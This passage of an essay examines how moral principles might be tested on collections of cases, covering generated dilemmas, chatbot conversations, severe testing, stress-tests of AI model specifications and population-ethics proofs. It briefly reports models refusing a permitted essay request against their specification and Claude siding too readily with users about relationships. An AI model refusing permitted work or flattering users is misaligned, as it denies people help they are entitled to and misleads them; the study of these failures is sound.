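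When a model writes the cases, their topics depend largely on the prompt. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) assigned 40% of its dilemmas to personal relationships and 30% to etiquette and other small daily choices. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers wrote a list of 20 scenarios, which they call exhaustive, covering areas such as family, healthcare and social media. GPT-4o then wrote 200 dilemmas per scenario for each pair of conflicting values, so every pair has 4,000 dilemmas based on the same 20 scenarios.

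Chiu and colleagues generated over 50,000 dilemmas, removed values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, then took 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics. This prevents any topic from dominating, but makes rare topics as prominent as common ones. Fairness was the most common concern in the final set, appearing in 35% of the dilemmas. In the phone study, it appeared in 13.9% of the events, far behind care. The two projects counted differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of how daily life in GPT-4's dilemmas differs from daily life as people report it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) had to add dilemmas about purity and authority from Reddit, and discarded some generated dilemmas as unclear.

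To compare their 1,360 dilemmas with real ones, Chiu and colleagues took 30 forum posts and found the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged about half of the 90 matches to be truly similar. This is decent for a set of that size, but it only shows that the set resembles the forum, which has the gaps already described.

The hardest cases to collect are wrongs that nobody noticed. A manager who doesn't realize that he always interrupts the same colleague will not post about it or report it when the phone study prompts him. The study might still record it, because it also asked people about acts done to them. But if the colleague has stopped noticing too, no source in the table would include it. Whole societies can also fail to notice a wrong. If researchers had run the phone study among slaveholders in 1800, few would have reported owning slaves as an immoral act. Revealing such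 wrongs is one of the best things a moral principle can do, but a dataset of wrongs that people already recognize can't test whether a principle does this.

### What people ask AI systems

Conversations with chatbots might fill some of these gaps, because people ask chatbots things they would never post in public. According to the abstract of a 2025 conference paper, *An Ethical Dataset from Real-World Interactions Between Users and Large Language Models*, existing datasets consist of examples people wrote on instruction, and so miss much of what users type.

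Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Ethics was one of five categories, including parenting and law, that made up the remaining quarter.

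More of the questions may have been moral than this suggests, because each conversation counted only under its main topic. A woman who asked whether to leave her elderly father for a job abroad would probably appear under careers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, also assigned each one a main subject, and health was the largest, at about one in ten. Someone looking for moral cases would have to search inside such categories.

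How researchers search conversations strongly affects which moral questions they find. Anthropic counted questions about what a particular person should do and excluded requests for opinions in general terms. Wingate and colleagues, by contrast, wanted questions of deep significance, such as whether suicide is always wrong, and told the model that sorted the conversations to discard casual, low-stakes questions and generic practical advice. The first study would include a student's question about whether to charge her flatmate for stolen milk, but the second would not. Wingate and colleagues then narrowed 343 questions to the 150 on which models' mentions of religion fell furthest below what people expected. Many of these, such as "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?", describe no situation, so they would need more detail before anyone could use them as cases.

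Their conversations also came from WildChat, a public collection that Anthropic says leans towards casual and creative use. When Anthropic let outside researchers study its own data, a Stanford laboratory found that in over half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Many moral cases may therefore be hidden in requests that contain no moral question. An employer who asks for help wording a dismissal letter may never ask whether the dismissal is fair. An AI could find wrongs that nobody noticed by reading such requests and raising the moral question itself, though it would then be relying on its own sense of what matters.

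Real requests for moral advice can also be much longer than a vignette. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges in which people repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or drinking was all right. Such records include the repeated small failings that short cases leave out. But they still give only the user's side, and the AI's answers would make poor verdicts. Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with the user in 25% of conversations about relationships, sometimes concluding that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. A newer model did this about half as often in a test that used earlier conversations of this kind.

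More of these cases are becoming available. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 68,000 prompts for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) and found that, between 2023 and 2026, people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions. In a survey of 121 people for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. The true figure may be higher, since Cheng and colleagues found that people are often unaware of using chatbots this way.

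### Frequency and importance

Even a perfect sample of daily life might be the wrong set of test cases, because one rare decision can matter more than thousands of common ones. At the rate in the phone study, a person would have about 76,000 hours containing a moral event over 60 years. If one of those events is a decision about whether to withdraw a parent's life support, a random sample of 100,000 events from such lives would include that decision about once, among mostly favours, snubs and small lies. A principle could therefore be badly wrong about that decision with no visible effect on its score.

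This is a good objection to copying the proportions of daily life, but hospitals and courts keep records of many decisions about life support, so a programmer could add real ones. Common cases can also matter more than they seem to, as the unhappy marriage shows. A decision that each person rarely faces will also come up often for anyone who advises many people. If an AI system advised a billion people, and each faced a particular decision once in 60 years, that decision would come up about 46,000 times a day.

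Weighting cases by their stakes instead of their frequency requires deciding how many broken promises are as serious as one wrongful death, and moral theories disagree about this. A simple utilitarian would add up the harm on each side. Other philosophers think no number of minor disappointments could outweigh a death. A programmer who chose the weights would therefore favour some principles before the test began.

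People also have more evidence about everyday cases than about grave ones. They have kept, broken and forgiven many promises and seen what happened afterwards, but hardly anyone apart from doctors has much experience of withdrawing life support. The verdicts we can trust most are therefore often about the cases with the least at stake. Each verdict on a grave case needs more care, perhaps from people who have faced such cases.

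A programmer can avoid choosing weights, at least at first, by sorting the cases into a few bands according to their stakes and scoring each principle in each band. If one principle beats its rival in every band, from small favours to lost jobs to life-and-death decisions, it wins whatever the weights are. If it does better on favours but worse on life-and-death decisions, the weights matter, and the programmer can report how heavily those decisions would have to count for the rival to win.

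## Searching for cases that would change a principle

Most cases can't distinguish a principle from its rivals, no matter how a programmer weights them. Thomson overturned the ban on using people merely as a means by adding a stretch of track to the Switch case. Another 100,000 variants of Switch without that track would not have overturned it. The strongest argument for using machines is therefore that they could search an enormous number of cases for the few that would change a principle.

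### What makes a test severe

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2019) says in *Severe Testing* that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. Testing a principle on many cases is therefore not a severe test if the principle was bound to pass them all.

Thomson's 1985 principle allows someone to turn an existing threat onto another person if the means of doing so don't infringe that person's rights. Like the ban on using people merely as a means, it permits throwing the switch and forbids pushing the man. The two principles disagree about the loop case and about the bystander who must cross the workman's land without permission to reach the switch. Suppose that exactly one principle is right, that both are equally likely at first, and that 80% of verdicts on such cases are correct.

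| Evidence so far | Chance that Thomson's principle is right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10,000 variants of Switch, which both principles permit | 50% |
| The same, plus a verdict that one may turn the trolley in the loop case | 80% |
| The same, plus a verdict that one may cross the workman's land | 50% |

The 10,000 verdicts have no effect because they are equally likely whichever principle is right. The loop verdict is four times as likely if Thomson's principle is right, so it is stronger evidence than all of them combined. The verdict about the land favours the ban by the same factor.

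The chance returns to 50% only because we assumed that one of the two principles must be right. Each has now failed a test, so probably neither is right as it stands. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) stresses that severe testing considers alternatives but is not a comparative account. Doing better than one rival doesn't show that a principle is right if both could be wrong.

Machines can find cases like these with little human effort, because working out what two precise principles imply about a case doesn't require judging what is right in it. If the principles disagree about only 100 of 100,000 cases, one person could judge those 100 in under three and a half hours, at two minutes each. Judging the full set would take about 3,300 hours.

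Searching for conflicts between a principle and a stock of existing verdicts works much less well. Suppose a principle is wrong about 100 of the 100,000 cases, and 2% of the verdicts are wrong. The search will find about 98 real counterexamples and 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of them will be real. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) warns of the same danger in statistics, where cherry-picking and data dredging can often lead researchers to infer effects that don't exist. The remedy is to collect new verdicts on the cases the search finds. If errors are independent, about 71% of the conflicts that a second verdict confirms will be real, and 99% of those that a third also confirms.

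### How the search would work

Vision researchers already choose test cases this way. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed comparing neural networks on images that they classify differently, because any answer a person gives must then disagree with at least one network. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) used the method to compare six networks as models of how people judge differences between faces. On faces chosen so that the networks' predictions differed, one network matched people significantly better than the other five, and a second set of such faces gave the same result.

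These researchers wanted to predict what people see, so people's answers were the standard. In ethics, people's verdicts may be wrong. With that reservation, a programmer could search for telling moral cases as follows:

1. Take two principles that fit the verdicts collected so far, generate cases, and keep the ones on which the principles disagree.
2. Vary one feature of such a case until the verdict flips, to find out what the verdict depends on.
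3. Revise the principle, then test it on cases that played no part in the revision.
4. Send the cases that remain in dispute to people.

Thomson left open how stringent a right must be for her principle to count it, and varying one feature of a case could help answer that. A program could write 1,000 versions of the case about the workman's land, ordered by how badly the bystander treats him, from stepping on his lawn to breaking his leg. It would ask for a verdict on the middle version, then on the middle of whichever half must contain the change from "permissible" to "wrong", and so on. Ten verdicts would be enough to find where the change occurs.

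One mistaken verdict can send this search into the wrong half of the remaining versions, and later verdicts won't correct the error. If each of ten verdicts has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 82%. Asking several people about each version, with each person judging only one, would be safer. Even then, the search assumes that the verdict changes only once along the ranking, and that someone can rank harms as different as a broken window and an insult.

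Held-back cases become a less reliable test the more often they are used to choose between revisions. Suppose a programmer writes 20 revisions of a principle, each of which fits 90% of cases in general, and tests them all on the same 100 held-back cases. If the revisions fail on different cases, the best will fit about 95 of the 100 by luck. The programmer needs a new set of cases to measure how well that revision fits cases in general. The held-back cases should also include some on which the old and revised principles disagree, since only those can show whether the revision is an improvement.

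People may still disagree about a case after discussing it. *Living constitutions* (2026), which concerns written principles for national AI models, proposes a way to record such disagreement. A provision counts as contested if good-faith disagreement persists after informed deliberation and follows people's social position. The constitution then includes a main version of the provision and one or more minority versions, all of which are reviewed later. When a contested provision applies, the model may present the range of reasonable views or leave the decision to a human. A programmer testing principles could similarly record each side's verdict and the principle that verdict supports. Keeping only the majority verdict would hide how much the result depended on a disputed case.

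### Models that search and repair by themselves

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models can find counterexamples and repair definitions without help. The test started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including lying, cheating and consent. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated.

Some of the counterexamples were good. One model's counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. All five human judges (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this. But on average they accepted only 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had written them, accepted 60%.

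Later rounds worked less well. Opus accepted 69% of its own first counterexamples, but only 17% to 30% of those in the second half of a ten-round chain. In 50-round chains that mixed three other models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of its accuracy stopped improving after two rounds. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs didn't help.

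The definitions' accuracy did not keep rising as valid counterexamples became rarer, so the definitions were probably not close to perfect. It seems more likely that the models were adding exceptions for problems that didn't exist, a form of overfitting. Drucker and Mahowald did not give people the same task, so their results don't show whether people would do better over 50 rounds. The models are also no longer the best available, and a definition of "game" is not a moral principle. Still, the results suggest running two or three rounds from many starting principles instead of 50 rounds from one, with people checking each counterexample before a model revises the principle.

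### Choosing the order of the cases

A search also has to present its cases in some order. In *Directed reflective equilibrium*, Slavny, Spiekermann and colleagues (2021) add guidance to Rawls's method on the order in which to consider different types of case. They classify hypothetical cases by function along two dimensions, representation (roughly, how a case stands for other situations) and elicitation (roughly, how it draws out a judgment).

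The same four philosophers had earlier suggested treating thought experiments as models of real situations, in *Exemplary Examples* (Spiekermann, Axelsen and colleagues, 2017). They argue there that an outlandish case is less useful for prompting intuitions if nobody can flesh it out into a realistic one. Dowding reports that Slavny and colleagues also suggest a hub-and-spoke approach, in which a simple imaginary case is the hub and the spokes lead to the more complicated cases to which we apply its lesson. Dowding objects that few moral stories have a structure exact enough for this.

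A search program can use both simplified and realistic cases because they serve different functions. A simplified case, such as the loop version of the trolley problem, can reveal which feature changes a verdict. Realistic cases about airbags or vaccines can then show whether that feature still matters when many other considerations are present. A program that pooled the two kinds and counted conflicts would lose this information.

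Dowding also warns that the order in which philosophers published their examples may have affected their conclusions. A deliberately chosen order could do the same, but if researchers state the order and their reasons for it, critics can try another and see whether they arrive at the same principle.

### Stress-testing a written set of principles

The largest search of this kind so far tested the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and, for each pair, had three models write a user request that forced any answer to trade one value against the other.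 In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

The models also wrote two more versions of each request, one leaning towards each value, which tripled the number of requests. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they identified a varied subset of 300,000. Some risky topics are scarce because the models refused to write about them.

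Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a scenario as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using the value with the larger standard deviation. If six models scored 6 and six scored 3, for example, the disagreement would be 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

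The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three models as judges. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models had disagreed little, and in 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. The higher rate is surprising because varied answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. If the models try very different answers and all of them fail, the specification may not allow any answer.

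Zhang and colleagues read some of these scenarios and found three kinds of gap:

- **Contradiction.** The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research or harm, both answering and refusing can break a rule.
- **Ambiguity.** The specification asks for an objective point of view. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and neither was clearly neutral.
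- **Too little detail.** When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others just refused, but the judges passed them all.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. One judge passed a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked, because it contained nothing false. Another failed it because the omission made it inaccurate.

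Two later papers use such disagreement to find unclear wording. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) keeps a list of principles fixed and compares several ways of combining them into a decision, including a majority vote among the principles and a model's own reading of the list. The more the results differ, the more the list leaves unsettled. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that traces each disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction for a person to review. The system uses models from different companies because models from the same family share biases and may agree about a passage even when it is unclear.

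These methods are useful for finding unclear or conflicting principles, but a clear principle can still be wrong. If the specification had plainly told models to help employers cheat their workers, and every model had complied, there would have been no disagreement to find. In a milder example from the study, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says that no topic is off limits. Because the models all agreed, only the check against the specification revealed the conflict.

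### Proving a conflict

A proof can do something that no search through cases can. Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. These four claims about it each seem plausible:

1. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
2. It is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living.
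3. If two populations are the same size, it is better to have more total welfare, shared equally, than less, shared unequally.
4. A million people with excellent lives are better than any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Now compare three populations, counting a life at level 1 or 2 as barely worth living:

| Population | Number of people and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
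| A | 1 million at level 100 | 100 million |
| B | The same 1 million at level 101, and 1 billion more at level 1 | 1,101 million |
| C | 1,001 million at level 2 | 2,002 million |

The second claim implies that B is better than A, and the third implies that C is better than B. The first then implies that C is better than A, which contradicts the fourth, so the four claims can't all be true. The argument adapts one by Derek Parfit, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned into an impossibility theorem in 1989. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar results from weaker assumptions.

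Someone testing theories on cases would find that judging outcomes by total welfare violates the fourth claim, and that judging them by average welfare violates the second. They could test 1,000 more theories without learning whether the next would also violate a claim. The theorem covers every theory, including those nobody has thought of. But it doesn't show which claim to give up. Some philosophers reject the fourth and accept that C is better than A, while others deny that adding the extra people is an improvement.

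AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics by searching on a very large scale. This works especially well when a computer can check each result, because a program can then make millions of failed attempts without anyone reading them. A computer can't check moral verdicts or principles in this way, although it can check whether claims contradict one another. The logic program that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used on their dilemmas could confirm that two duties conflicted, but not that either was really a duty.

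An AI could search for small sets of plausible moral claims that can't all be true, and a computer could check every proof that a set is inconsistent. People would still have to decide whether the claims were plausible, whether their formal versions meant the same as the ordinary ones, and which claim to abandon.

### Cases that people misjudge or never consider

All of these methods except proof depend on verdicts that someone is already prepared to give. If the search had been run in Athens in the fourth century BC to test the principle that nobody may force an innocent person into lifelong labour, it would easily have found the decisive case, since slaves did much of the city's work. But most free Athenians would have called slavery permissible, so the program would have reported a counterexample to the principle. Thousands more cases about mines, farms and households would have seemed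 to confirm the counterexample. Because the verdicts would have been nearly unanimous, the program would have sent few cases to people as disputed, and a language model trained on the city's writings would probably have given the same verdicts.

Rawls's conditions for considered judgments don't solve this. They would exclude people with a stake in the answer, which means slaveholders but also slaves, who knew most about what slavery was like. Many free people who owned no slaves also accepted slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics who suggest that considered judgments may rest on prejudice.

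Aristotle reports that Greeks disliked calling captured Greeks slaves and preferred to keep the word for foreigners. A program that changed only a captive's nationality might therefore have found that the Athenians' verdict on enslaving the captive changed too. That would have given a critic of slavery a good argument, but the Athenians could have replied that nationality really did make a moral difference, and the program could not have shown whether they were right.

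The decisive case is more likely to be missing when it involves animals. A programmer who tests principles of fairness on disputes between people will have no case about a hen in a cage. Searching for cases where rival principles disagree won't produce one if none of the rival principles covers hens, or if they all imply that hens don't matter, so someone has to think of including animals first.

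In 1789, Jeremy Bentham pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, and concluded that what matters is whether a creature can suffer. His readers already believed that babies mattered, and he used that belief to challenge their view of animals, which they had hardly considered. An AI that varied species and intelligence separately could produce thousands of such comparisons. But a reader could always answer that the baby is human and the horse is not, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show whether that difference matters.
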